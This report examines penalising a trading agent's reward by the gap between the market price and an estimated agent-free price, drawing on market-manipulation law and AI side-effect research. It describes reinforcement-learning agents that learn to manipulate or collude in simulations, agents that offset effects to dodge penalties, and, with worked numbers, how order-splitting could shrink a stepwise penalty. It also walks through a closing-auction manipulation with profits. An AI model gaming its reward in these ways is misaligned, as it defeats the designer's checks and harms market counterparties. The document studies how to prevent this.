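# Counterfactual price benchmarks for measuring artificial price in a trading agent's reward

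## What the proposal is and the market terms it uses

A counterfactual price benchmark is an estimate of what a market price would have been if a particular trader had not taken part. Economists use such estimates in manipulation cases to work out how far a suspect moved a price. They could also help train a trading agent, a program that learns by trial and error which orders to send. An agent trained only for profit can learn to make money by manipulating prices. The proposal is to reduce the agent's reward by a penalty that grows with the gap between the actual price and the benchmark.

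### Orders, prices and price impact

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell, with their prices and quantities. Traders can submit a limit order, which stays in the book at a stated price, or a market order, which trades immediately against the limit orders already there. The best bid is the highest price posted by a buyer, the best ask is the lowest price posted by a seller, and the midpoint price is the average of the two. With a best bid of $99.98 and a best ask of $100.02, the midpoint is $100, even if nobody has traded at that price.

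Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. For example, a large market purchase uses up the sell orders at $100.02, then those at $100.03, and so on upwards, and other traders who notice the demand may raise their own quotes. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses a standard model that splits impact into two parts. Temporary impact worsens the price the trader gets on the current order and then disappears, so it is only a cost to the trader. Permanent impact shifts the market price for everyone who trades afterwards, so it can also raise the value of something else the trader owns. Because impact is expensive, an institution buying a large amount usually splits the purchase into many small orders, which together are called a metaorder.

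The examples from here on use the same small market so that their numbers are comparable. The price starts at $100 and rises by $2 for every 1,000 shares bought net of sales, or $0.002 per share. This linear impact is a simplification, since impact in real markets usually grows less than proportionally with order size. If the trades carry no information about the asset's value, the impact fades and the price returns to $100.

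The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth given all information about its future payments. An informed trader knows something about that value that the price does not yet reflect. When an informed trader buys, the price rises, and there is no reason for it to fall back. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes this as the useful side of trading, in which people who look for mispriced assets move prices towards fair value while trying only to make a return. A charge for moving the price would also fall on these traders unless its designer found a way to exempt them.

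### Contracts that pay out on a price

A trader gains most from moving a price when they hold contracts tied to it. A reference price is a published price, such as a closing or settlement price, that determines what other contracts pay. It is usually called a "financial benchmark", but that term is easy to confuse with the estimated price that the proposal needs. *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (End, Haas and Leonard, 2026) notes that commercial contracts worth trillions of dollars are priced from reference prices, and that derivative markets settle on them.

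Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, treat a reference price as a statistical estimate of a market value, computed from the reports or transactions of people whose profits depend on the result. Those people may therefore have a reason to distort the data, a weakness many reference prices share. The reason is stronger when the volume of contracts settled on the price is large compared with the volume of trades used to calculate it. Zhang (2019) observes that the contract volume is often much larger.

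Suppose a trader in the example market holds 10,000 contracts, each of which pays the closing price of one share in cash. A closing auction sets that price, and every buyer in the auction pays it. The trader has no view about the company but buys 5,000 shares in the auction, which raises the close from $100 to $110. The contracts pay $10 more each, a gain of $100,000. The shares cost $110 each and are worth $100 once the price impact fades, a loss of $50,000. The trader therefore gains $50,000 overall. The people on the other side of the contracts lose $100,000, and whoever sold the shares at $110 gains $50,000.

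The size of the purchase was not arbitrary. If the trader buys q shares, the close rises by 0.002q dollars. The contracts gain 10,000 × 0.002q and the shares lose q × 0.002q, so that

profit = 0.002q × (10,000 − q).

| Shares bought | Closing price | Gain on contracts | Loss on shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $102 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| 2,500 | $105 | $50,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
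| 5,000 | $110 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 7,500 | $115 | $150,000 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| 10,000 | $120 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

Profit peaks at 5,000 shares, half the number of contracts. It stays positive while there are more contracts than shares bought, which is why Zhang's observation about volumes is worrying. Without the contracts, the same purchases would lose 0.002q² dollars, so nobody would make them for their own sake. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) also found that a manipulator in simulated markets did worse on its trades but better on its holdings tied to the reference price.

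### What an agent learns from a profit reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, by reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, including its holdings, the current price and the time left. It picks an action, here an order to buy, sell or cancel, and gets back a number, the reward. Over many practice runs, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward, in which later rewards usually count somewhat less than immediate ones. The designer's intentions shape the policy only through the reward and the limits on the available actions.

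*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls profit and loss the "natural" reward for a trading agent. It calculates profit and loss partly from changes in the midpoint price, which raise or lower the value of the agent's holdings. The calculation doesn't depend on who moved the midpoint. An agent in the position of the trader with 10,000 contracts would receive the same $50,000 for raising the closing price as for a correct forecast that earned $50,000, and training would reinforce both.

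There is qualified experimental evidence that learners find such profits. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated market where buying and selling in the right pattern could make money from price impact alone. The agent had to begin and end with no shares, so a general rise in the market could not help it. After 500 practice episodes, it had settled on buying for twenty steps and selling everything at the last one. Over 1,000 fresh simulations, this earned a small but statistically significant profit at two lower levels of volatility. At the highest level, which the researchers took from Microsoft's share price, neither the agent nor the strategies computed with full knowledge of the market earned a statistically significant profit. The reward also credited the agent at each step with the value of what it bought. The researchers attribute the direction of trading to this, since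 the agent sold first when the sign was reversed. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how the reward was calculated and not from anything the agent had learned about impact.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) more directly addresses the suspicion that designers built in the manipulation. Its agent at first received a bonus for completing manipulation cycles. When it was retrained on final return alone, it still ran 6 to 11 cycles, compared with 8 to 10 with the bonus, and its average profit rose from 43% to 51%. Goldstein (2026) also reports that simulated reinforcement-learning traders find ways to collude and even to manipulate prices. These results come from artificial markets, but the incentive they illustrate is the ordinary one in the table above.

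### The reward with a charge for the gap

The proposal changes the reward to

reward = trading profit − λ × D(observed price − price benchmark).

*Trading profit* is the agent's income from sales and contract payments, minus purchases and fees, plus the value of any leftover holdings at a stated price. The *observed price* is the actual market price at the moment of interest, which in the example is the close.

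The agent-free price is the price the market would have shown if the agent had not sent its orders. Nobody can observe this price, so the proposal uses an estimate of it, called the *price benchmark*. The *gap* is the observed price minus the price benchmark. *D* is a rule that turns the gap into a size, so that the agent loses reward for pushing a price down just as it does for pushing it up. The simplest choice for D is the gap's absolute value, and another is its square. The weight *λ* (lambda) sets how many dollars of reward the agent loses for each unit of D.

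With the simplest D, a perfect benchmark of $100, and a weight of $10,000 per dollar of gap, buying 5,000 shares opens a $10 gap and incurs a charge of $100,000. The agent's reward is then a loss of $50,000, whereas doing nothing would have brought zero. For a purchase of any size q, the charge of 10,000 × 0.002q exactly cancels the gain on the contracts and leaves the agent with −0.002q², the same as a trader with no contracts. The weight here equals the number of contracts, and a smaller weight would have left some manipulation profitable.

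In practice the benchmark will be wrong by some amount. The benchmark error is the price benchmark minus the real agent-free price, and it follows from the definitions that

gap = the agent's real effect on the price − benchmark error.

If the estimate had been $104 when the agent-free price was $100, the benchmark error would be $4, and the agent would pay for only $6 of the $10 by which it moved the close. Ordinary statistical error of this kind might average out over many trades, but that is less likely with a learning agent because, as Hall writes, "whatever measure is specified in the reward function is targeted". The benchmark is part of that measure, so an agent may learn to raise its reward by trading where the estimate is poor.

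A small gap also does not mean that the conduct is lawful. Market abuse law has its own notion of an artificial price, roughly one that does not reflect the ordinary forces of supply and demand. An honest order can also have a large impact on the price.

### How far the idea has got

Nobody appears to have published a trading agent trained with exactly this penalty, but several of its components are in use, usually for other purposes.

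Profit minus a weighted penalty is a common form of reward. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), the penalty applies to holding the asset while the market is crashing. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises market impact because impact makes a large order more expensive to carry out, so the agent's incentive matches its designer's goal. The trader with 10,000 contracts is in the opposite position because it is paying to move the price.

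*Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2026) also uses a penalty on a price gap. It simulates a market of learning traders whose reward falls when the midpoint strays from the fundamental price, and falls further the longer the midpoint stays on the same side. The penalty closely resembles the formula above, but it measures the gap from fundamental value, which the simulation supplies, rather than from the price in one trader's absence, and it applies regardless of who caused the deviation. It is meant to teach all the traders that prices tend to stay near fundamentals, so that the simulated market behaves more like a real one.

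*Learning Optimal Liquidation with Closing Auctions* (2026) addresses the problem through the profit term. Its agent sells shares into a closing auction and may shift the auction price with its own orders, so the reward values unsold shares separately from that price. This removes one way for the agent to profit from its own price impact, but it would not stop the agent from profiting through outside contracts that pay the closing price.

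The work closest in purpose to this proposal is *Learning Not to Spoof*, in which Byrd (2022) trained an agent to avoid spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, often to give a false impression of demand. Byrd first trained a detector that scores the last twenty order actions from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble spoofing, then multiplied the agent's reward for closing a profitable position by one minus that score. In a simulated market, the agent without this correction earned an average of $61,764 a day, with a mean detector score of 0.755. The agent with the correction earned $19,987 and scored 0.072. An agent that could not cancel orders, and so could not spoof, earned $405.

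So a correction to the reward can change what a trading agent learns and still leave it with a profit. But Byrd's correction relies on a detector of known patterns and, as Byrd acknowledges, can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises. The manipulator in the example market sends one plain purchase into an auction and cancels nothing, which is not spoofing. A charge on the gap would penalise this purchase if somebody can estimate the counterfactual price. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an earlier model that also starts from named practices, spoofing and a related tactic called pinging, and uses it to study what makes them attractive to a trader.

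Outside finance, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) takes much the same approach as the price proposal. It estimates how a recommender system would change its users' preferences, compares that change with a set of "safe shifts", and penalises the system for the difference. In simulation, the penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. The paper acknowledges that human preferences have no ground truth to check against and that the results may not carry over to real users. The agent-free price also lacks a ground truth.

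People who write about trading agents that learn have mostly asked for safeguards in general terms. Tsaknaki and colleagues leave "explicit no-manipulation constraints" to future research. Hall suggests training these agents to respect regulators' rules, and Byrd recommends that firms run a collection of detectors.

Trading firms have had little occasion to try any of this. According to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, firms mostly use AI for modules inside larger trading systems, such as price forecasts, and human traders supervise the whole system. The main safeguards, such as price collars and limits on order size, are outside the AI and check its output before an order reaches the market. A limit on order size would restrict the manipulator in the example only if it were below 5,000 shares, and it would restrict an honest buyer of 5,000 shares equally.

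Evidence on whether a charge for the gap would do better has to come from work on the proposal's separate parts: research on estimating price impact, court cases in which experts reconstructed a missing price, simulations in which agents learned to manipulate, and AI safety work on penalising an agent for its side effects.

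## Deciding what "artificial" should mean

Before estimating a benchmark, researchers have to decide what the gap between it and the actual price should measure. If "artificial" describes any price the agent has moved, the benchmark is the price that would have occurred without the agent. If it describes a price the agent has moved away from fair value, the benchmark is fundamental value. If it describes a price the agent moved with orders it had no economic reason to send except to move the price, the benchmark is the price that the agent's remaining orders would have produced.

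The manipulator in the example market fits all of these descriptions. The purchase lifted the close from $100 to $110, the shares were worth $100, and the trader wanted them only because of the 10,000 contracts. But the same purchase of 5,000 shares could have the same effect on the close in other circumstances. A pension fund might buy the shares to invest new contributions that day. Or the shares might be worth $112, and the trader with the contracts, unaware of this, might buy them only to raise the close.

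| Buyer of 5,000 shares | Moved the price? | Moved it away from fair value? | Had no other reason to buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader with contracts, shares worth $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pension fund, shares worth $100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trader with contracts, shares worth $112 | Yes | No | Yes |

The gap between the close and the agent-free price is $10 in every row, as it would be for an informed trader. A penalty on the gap would therefore be the same for all these buyers, so it measures artificial price only if "artificial" means "moved by the agent". The word does not have that meaning in US or EU law.

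### What the law requires

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps in the United States, applies a four-part test for price manipulation. It restated the test when it adopted its current rules, in *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011). The CFTC has to show that

1. the accused had the ability to influence market prices,
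2. the accused specifically intended to bring about a price, or a trend in prices, out of line with "legitimate forces of supply and demand",
3. artificial prices existed, and
4. the accused caused them.

The second part contains the usual definition of an artificial price. It gives no price level and no method for finding one, and the word "legitimate" causes most of the difficulty. Every purchase is demand in the plain sense, including the manipulator's purchase of 5,000 shares. Someone therefore has to decide which orders are legitimate, and the definition gives no rule for this.

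The CFTC says that showing a price is artificial sometimes takes economic analysis, but in other cases the artificial price will "follow inescapably" from what the trader did. Its example is the Di Placido case, in which a trader passed over the best bids and offers and traded at worse prices in order to influence a settlement price based on average trade prices. CME Group, an exchange operator, objected that presuming an artificial price from the trader's conduct merges two parts of the test, the existence of an artificial price and its cause. The CFTC denied this and said that it would not presume an artificial price in every case.

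The test has been hard to meet. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) quotes a CFTC commissioner who said in 2010 that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years. That case was Di Placido. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the CFTC an additional power aimed at fraud that the agency used to write Rule 180.1.

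Rule 180.1, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices* (updated in January 2025), makes it unlawful to "intentionally or recklessly" use a "manipulative device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with swaps, futures and sales of commodities in interstate commerce. It also covers misleading statements of material fact, conduct that operates as a fraud or deceit, and false reports about market conditions, along with attempts at any of these, but it does not use the words "artificial price".

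Two oil industry associations asked the CFTC to require proof that the deceptive conduct had made market conditions materially different from what they would have been without it. This would, in effect, have written a counterfactual benchmark into the rule. The CFTC refused, reasoning that a violation can occur without affecting the market or the price. An effect on the price may still serve as evidence.

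In Europe the main provision is Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (consolidated text, European Union, 2024). Under it, market manipulation includes any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that "secures, or is likely to secure" a price "at an abnormal or artificial level". Article 12 does not define "artificial". Traders have a defence if they can establish that they acted for legitimate reasons and in line with an accepted market practice. When regulators decide whether to accept a practice under Article 13, one criterion is how well it safeguards "the interplay of supply and demand", a European counterpart to the American phrase.

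Some other conduct listed in Article 12 resembles trading in the example market. The article covers buying or selling at the close in a way that misleads investors who act on the closing price, and any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a reference price. It explicitly includes orders sent by algorithms. Amendments to the regulation took effect in June 2026, but Ackroyd explains in *Market abuse amendments to EU MAR* that they concern when companies must disclose inside information.

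| Rule | Must an artificial price have existed? | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 180.2, price manipulation | Yes | Specific intent |
| US Rule 180.2, attempted manipulation | No, an intent to affect the price and an act towards it are enough | Specific intent |
| US Rule 180.1, fraud-based manipulation | No | Intent or recklessness |
| EU Article 12, securing an artificial price | No, a likely one is enough | None stated |
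| EU Article 12, misleading signals | No | None stated |

Of the rules in the table, only the completed US offence of price manipulation always requires proof that an artificial price existed. For the others, a benchmark would at most supply evidence. The intent requirements in the last column also matter for a trading program, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to have specific intent. The two EU provisions do not mention intent.

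European supervisors look for manipulation partly through a list of indicators, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) extended. Supervisors may now consider trades by someone who has no large position in the asset but would gain or lose from a change in its price, for instance because of a debt covenant. Under the annexes, a partial price reversal can count, and time frames can be shorter or longer than a trading day, particularly where algorithms are involved. In the example market, a supervisor could point to the trader's contracts and to the price's return from $110 to $100. Neither observation requires an estimate of the agent-free price, although the reversal gives a rough idea of it.

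### A case in which the missing price was known

A federal court in New York decided *CFTC v. Wilson* on 30 November 2018. The case is a good test for a price benchmark because the price without the defendants was unusually easy to work out. The defendants were DRW, a firm that trades with its own money, and its founder, Don Wilson. From 2010, DRW traded a new futures contract based on interest rate swaps. In a swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate on a notional sum and the other pays a rate that varies with the market. Traders quote the price of a swap as its fixed rate. DRW was on the side that pays the fixed rate, so its existing contracts gained value when the quoted rate rose.

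The exchange published a daily settlement price, which determined how much cash one side of each contract owed the other. It took electronic bids into account if there were any, and otherwise used the rates on ordinary uncleared swaps, which two parties agree directly without a clearing house. DRW was the only electronic bidder, and it bid above those rates. By August 2011 the settlement price was above the uncleared rate by about 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for ten-year contracts and about 100 for thirty-year contracts. On a notional $100 million, paying those differences every year would add up to $2.5 million over ten years and $30 million over thirty, before discounting for the delay.

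The uncleared rate is a nearly ideal benchmark here because the exchange's own procedure would have produced it if DRW had sent no bids. Using it would have required no model of price impact, and the benchmark error would have been close to zero. DRW's bids caused a gap from that rate of 25 basis points at ten years and 100 at thirty.

But the futures contract was not worth the same as an uncleared swap, because under the futures contract the losing side paid the winning side in cash every day, and the winning side kept the interest on that cash. Suppose interest rates are 3% and are equally likely to rise to 4% or fall to 2%, and that the party paying the fixed rate gains $1 million in the first case and loses $1 million in the second. If rates rise, that party receives $1 million and can invest it at 4%, which earns $40,000 a year. If rates fall, it has to find $1 million but can borrow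 it at 2%, which costs $20,000 a year. The two payments of $1 million cancel out on average, but the interest leaves the party paying the fixed rate ahead by an average of $10,000 a year.

This advantage, called the convexity effect, tends to be larger for longer contracts, because rates have more time to move and the cash earns interest for longer. An ordinary uncleared swap did not offer it, so a trader who understood the futures contract would agree to pay a higher fixed rate on it. DRW understood this and bid higher rates.

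The court found that DRW's bids were closer to the contract's value than the uncleared rates were. If the convexity effect puts that value v basis points above the uncleared rate, and the settlement price is g basis points above the same rate, the settlement price is closer to the value whenever v is more than half of g. DRW could therefore have overbid by a fair amount and still improved the price. On the August 2011 figures, the court's finding holds if the convexity effect was worth more than 12.5 basis points at ten years and more than 50 at thirty.

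The CFTC's expert maintained that the settlement prices were artificial but could not name a price that would not have been artificial. The obvious candidate was the uncleared rate, but it ignored the convexity effect. It also hardly reflected supply and demand for this contract, since DRW's bids were the only electronic demand. The agent-free price is sometimes just the output of a formula applied when no one is bidding.

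A gap penalty would have charged DRW for the full 25 and 100 basis points. If the weight λ had matched the size of DRW's position, the charge would have cancelled the position's entire gain from the higher settlement price, just as it did for the manipulator in the example market. A trading agent in DRW's place would have had good reason to stop bidding, and the settlement price would have returned to a rate further from the contract's value. A more accurate estimate of the agent-free price would not have helped, because the estimate was already about as accurate as it could be.

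### Whether a bad motive makes a price artificial

The CFTC argued that DRW's intent made the price illegitimate. A price should reflect how much people want the contract, but a bid posted to raise the settlement price reflects the bidder's interest in that price. On this view, the price is artificial at any level, so the regulator does not need to say what it should have been. Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* describes Wilson's efforts to move the price as admitted and successful, which left the question of whether the result was artificial.

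According to the Jim Hamilton blog (2018), which covers financial regulation, the court called the expert's conclusions "absurd", "near religious" and "circular". The charge of circularity matters most, because the four-part test requires separate proof of intent and of an artificial price. If a bid is illegitimate because the bidder meant to move the price, and the price is artificial because the bid was illegitimate, then proof of intent is also proof of an artificial price, and the third part of the test is redundant. The second part forbids an intent to create an artificial price, but on the CFTC's reading that would be no more than an intent to move the price. Anyone who holds a contract, thinks it is undervalued and bids for more contracts in the hope that the price will rise has such an intent.

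The CFTC's argument fits the manipulator in the example market better than it fits DRW. The manipulator pays $110 for shares worth $100 and would not want them at that price without the contracts, so its demand can reasonably be called not genuine. DRW wanted a higher settlement price, but it also had reason to buy at the prices it bid, and any seller could have accepted those bids. The argument from intent separates the two cases only if we also ask whether the order made sense apart from its effect on the price.

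The ruling is a limited guide to current law. According to the Jim Hamilton blog, the CFTC's chairman at the time pointed out that the case involved the agency's powers from before the Dodd-Frank Act. Rule 180.1, which took effect only on 15 August 2011, does not require an artificial price. But it does require fraud or manipulation, and the ruling does not settle whether openly posted bids of this kind could qualify.

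### Trigger and target

Ledgerwood and Carpenter, economists at the Brattle Group consultancy, offer a definition that tries to avoid the problem. They look for trades that lose money by themselves but make money elsewhere. In their framework, the *trigger* is the trades that move the price, the *target* is the positions that gain from the movement, and the *nexus* is the price that links the two. In the example market, the trigger is the purchase of 5,000 shares, which loses $50,000; the target is the 10,000 contracts, which gain $100,000; and the nexus is the closing price.

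In this framework, other traders assume that a buyer pays no more than the asset is worth to that buyer, so a deliberately overpriced purchase gives a false impression of value. Ledgerwood and Carpenter conclude that such trading resembles fraud and also contributes to an artificial price, so one analysis can serve both kinds of statute. The framework also explains how a trader with a small market share can move a price. Few competitors will match a losing bid, so the trader needs only a willingness to absorb losses, not market power in the usual sense. The same analysis can handle other triggers, such as a false rumour, which costs the manipulator nothing.

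Brattle economists proposed a definition along these lines to the CFTC during its 2011 consultation. The agency declined to adopt it and said it would consider all the facts and circumstances of each case.

The pension fund that buys 5,000 shares at $110 also loses $50,000 once the price falls back. It has no contracts that gain from a higher close, so under the framework there is no target and no manipulation. This improves on the gap penalty, which would be as large for the fund as for the manipulator.

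DRW had a target, its existing contracts, and a nexus, the settlement price. Whether it had a trigger depends on how one defines a loss. If the contracts were worth at least what DRW bid for them, buying at that price would have made sense without any effect on the settlement price, so there was no trigger, which agrees with the court's decision. But Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure losses against the trader's opportunity costs, so a profitable trade can still be "uneconomic" if the trader knowingly passed up a better one. If DRW could have bought the same contracts elsewhere at a rate nearer to the uncleared one, its higher bids would look like a sacrifice made to influence the settlement price. The framework therefore does not automatically clear DRW. The answer depends on what else DRW could have done with its money, which evidence could establish.

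Ledgerwood and Carpenter acknowledge that traders lose money for many innocent reasons, including a need to sell quickly and stupidity, so their definition requires the losing trades to be anomalous. A trader can also usually describe beliefs under which the trades looked sensible, and disproving that account may require evidence beyond trading data, such as emails, recordings or a whistleblower. The investigator may also be unable to see some of the positions that benefit.

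Part of this is easier for the designer of a trading agent, who wrote the reward and can look up any contracts it includes. The designer can run the agent in simulation with those contracts removed and see whether it still sends the same orders. That comparison does not depend on anyone's account of what the agent intended, but it fails if the agent's profit depends on positions the designer does not know about, such as contracts held by another part of the firm.

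A penalty closer to the legal idea of an artificial price would therefore apply only where the agent stands to gain from the gap and the orders that opened it make no economic sense without that gain. The first condition alone would exempt the pension fund but not DRW, whose contracts gained from every basis point. The second might exempt DRW as well, but the designer would have to know what the asset was worth, or at least what better trades were available, as well as estimate the agent-free price.

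## Choosing which orders to remove and what else to hold fixed

The agent-free price depends on which of the agent's orders the designer removes. The designer could remove the latest order, the day's orders or the whole strategy. If a firm has several agents, the designer could remove one or all of them. Other traders may also have reacted to the agent, so the designer has to decide whether to keep their reactions in the imagined market. Each choice gives a different price, even with a perfect model of the market.

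AI safety researchers faced much the same choices when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. They use the term "baseline" for what would have happened without some or all of the agent's actions.

### Three baselines and their faults

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

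reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The weight β corresponds to λ, and d measures how far the world is from the baseline. The price proposal is a special case in which the task is to make a profit and d depends only on the price. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on agents moving around small grids.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. The agent had to reach another square, and taking the sushi off the belt made the trip neither faster nor slower. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent was penalised for the customer's meal unless it interfered. On a scale from 0 (the sushi is taken) to 1 (the best behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a penalty with this baseline lowered the score to 0 under either of two measures of d.

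The market version of this baseline is the opening price. Suppose bad news during the day cuts the value of the shares, and their price, from $100 to $94. If the penalty is $10,000 per dollar of gap between the opening and closing prices, an agent that had not traded would be penalized $60,000. The penalty would therefore give the agent an incentive to manipulate the price. Buying 3,000 shares in the closing auction would lift the close back to $100 and avoid the penalty, at a loss of only $18,000 on the shares.

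The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The bad news affects this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to counteract it. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the intact vase counted as a deviation and the agent kept being penalized for it. With five of the eight measures of d, the agent learned to remove the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

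The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes only the latest action and keeps the earlier ones. The agent is penalized once for each effect, at the time it causes the effect, and gains nothing by undoing it later. With this baseline, every measure passed the vase test, and two of the three families of measures did well in all the main tests.

| Baseline | Market version | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The opening price | Charges the agent for moves it did not cause |
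| Inaction | The price if the agent had sent no orders since a chosen start | Can reward undoing useful effects |
| Stepwise inaction | The price if the agent had not sent its latest order | Loses track of earlier orders and their delayed effects |

### Splitting a purchase into small orders

The stepwise baseline can fail badly in a market, although it did best on the grids. Suppose the trader with 10,000 contracts buys 5,000 shares at once in the closing auction. The gap is $10, so the squared gap is 100. If the trader instead buys the shares during the afternoon in 100 steps of 50, and the impact does not fade before the close, each step raises the price by $0.10. With a baseline that resets at every step, each squared gap is 0.01 and the total is 1, although the price still ends at $110. With n equal steps the total is 100/n, so the agent can shrink the penalty toward zero by splitting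 the purchase into more steps.

At a weight of $1,000 per squared dollar, the charges total $100,000 for the single purchase and $1,000 for the split purchase. Splitting also reduces the loss on the shares from $50,000 to $25,250, because the early steps trade close to $100. Splitting therefore raises the agent's reward from −$50,000 to $73,750.

Using the gap's absolute value would prevent this, because a hundred gaps of $0.10 still add up to $10. But a designer may prefer to square the gap to penalise large distortions more than proportionally. The baseline then has to stay fixed while the agent builds its position.

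*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) shows how to keep such a charge consistent across small actions. In Chen's insurance setting, an AI agent pays a toll for the risk each action adds, equal to the increase in a function of the agent's cumulative exposure. Applying this formula to the squared gap would charge 0.01 for the first 50 shares. The next 50 take the gap from $0.10 to $0.20 and its square from 0.01 to 0.04, so the charge is 0.03. The last 50 take the gap from $9.90 to $10, and the charge is 1.99. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is 100, the same as for the single purchase. An agent that sold its shares back would need a refund under this formula, a case that does not arise in Chen's paper because exposures there only grow.

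The guarantee holds only inside what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, for example one legal entity, one class of asset and one rolling time window. Suppose the baseline resets overnight and the trader buys 2,500 shares on each of the last two days before settlement. The gap is then $5 each day, and the squares of the two gaps total 50, half the proper charge. Chen suggests using rolling windows, setting rules for related parties and adding together everything under common control.

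The result also requires that past actions matter only through the cumulative exposure. If price impact fades over time, the number of shares bought would not meet that condition, because 5,000 shares bought in the morning may affect the close less than 5,000 bought in the last minute. The gap itself is a better measure of exposure.

### Delayed effects and repairs

The stepwise baseline also misses effects that take time to appear. An Alignment Forum post, summarised by Flo in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline already includes its fall, because the agent's latest action made no difference to it. In a market, an agent's order at 3:00 may lead other traders to buy at 3:10. A baseline that removes only the agent's 3:10 order will still include those purchases.

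The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. After each action, the designer predicts the future twice, with and without that action, and assumes in both cases that the agent does nothing more. For a trading agent, this means comparing two predicted closing prices. The comparison detects the delayed purchases, but it does not prevent order splitting, because each small order still produces its own small gap between the two prices.

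Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a rollout of this kind ignores the actions an agent plans to take later. An agent that buys at noon and means to sell before the close would be penalized as if it were going to keep the shares. Lindner et al. suggest predicting what happens if the agent continues with its current policy.

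Rollouts leave another problem, which the forum post illustrates with a car approaching a red light. The car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and when it does, it is penalized for the predicted collision with a pedestrian. The penalty is the same whether or not the car later brakes. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to stop.

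Suppose an agent buys 5,000 shares at noon, raising the price from $100 to $110, and can return it to $100 by selling them before the close. The stepwise baseline with absolute gaps penalizes the agent for both $10 moves if it sells, but only for the first if it keeps the shares. With an inaction baseline measured at the close, selling reduces the penalty to zero, which encourages the offsetting that the designer should want in this case.

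But offsetting can also do damage. Suppose an informed agent buys 5,000 shares worth $112 each and raises the price from $100 to $110. If it is penalized at every later close for that gap, it has a reason to push the price back to $100, where the shares are more mispriced. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing an incidental effect, such as closing the door after leaving the house, from undoing the result of the task, such as putting the vase back. For tasks with a clear goal, they propose using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of achieving it, then protecting those consequences from offsetting. They leave open how to handle other tasks. Trading is a difficult case because a single $10 move may partly reflect information and partly temporary pressure from the order.

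Flo's summary includes a compromise for agents that earn rewards only occasionally, which is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. This suits contracts that pay out on known dates. The baseline would run from one settlement to the next and remove every order the agent sent in between. For a contract that settles monthly, the designer would have to estimate the price after a month without the agent, which is much harder than estimating it after an hour.

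### What replaces the missing orders

The market that remains after removing an agent's orders may itself be abnormal. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) stresses that a baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor desirable. The baseline is meant to filter out events that the agent did not cause. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably lead to a crash.

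A market maker, a trader that continually posts both bids and offers, is in a similar position. Suppose such an agent posts most of the bids in the example market and somebody sells 1,000 shares. With the agent present, the price falls to $98. Without it, the sale would use up the few remaining bids and take the price to $94. The $4 gap results in a $40,000 penalty for the agent, which had steadied the market. Likewise, without DRW's bids, the settlement price would have come from a formula that undervalued the contract.

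The designer could instead replace the agent's orders with ordinary ones. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action, which the designer specifies in advance or takes from a baseline policy. For the pension fund that needs 5,000 shares, the reference might be to buy them evenly through the day. If the impact of the early purchases had partly faded by the close, that schedule might leave the price at $104. An agent that bought everything in the closing auction would be penalised for a gap of $6, and one that followed the schedule would not be penalised.

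The resulting benchmark no longer estimates what the price would have been without the agent, and it includes a judgement about how the agent should have traded. This differs from most work on side effects, where, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact and not a standard of performance. The designer also has to know how many shares the agent really needs, or a manipulator could get its 5,000 shares included in the schedule.

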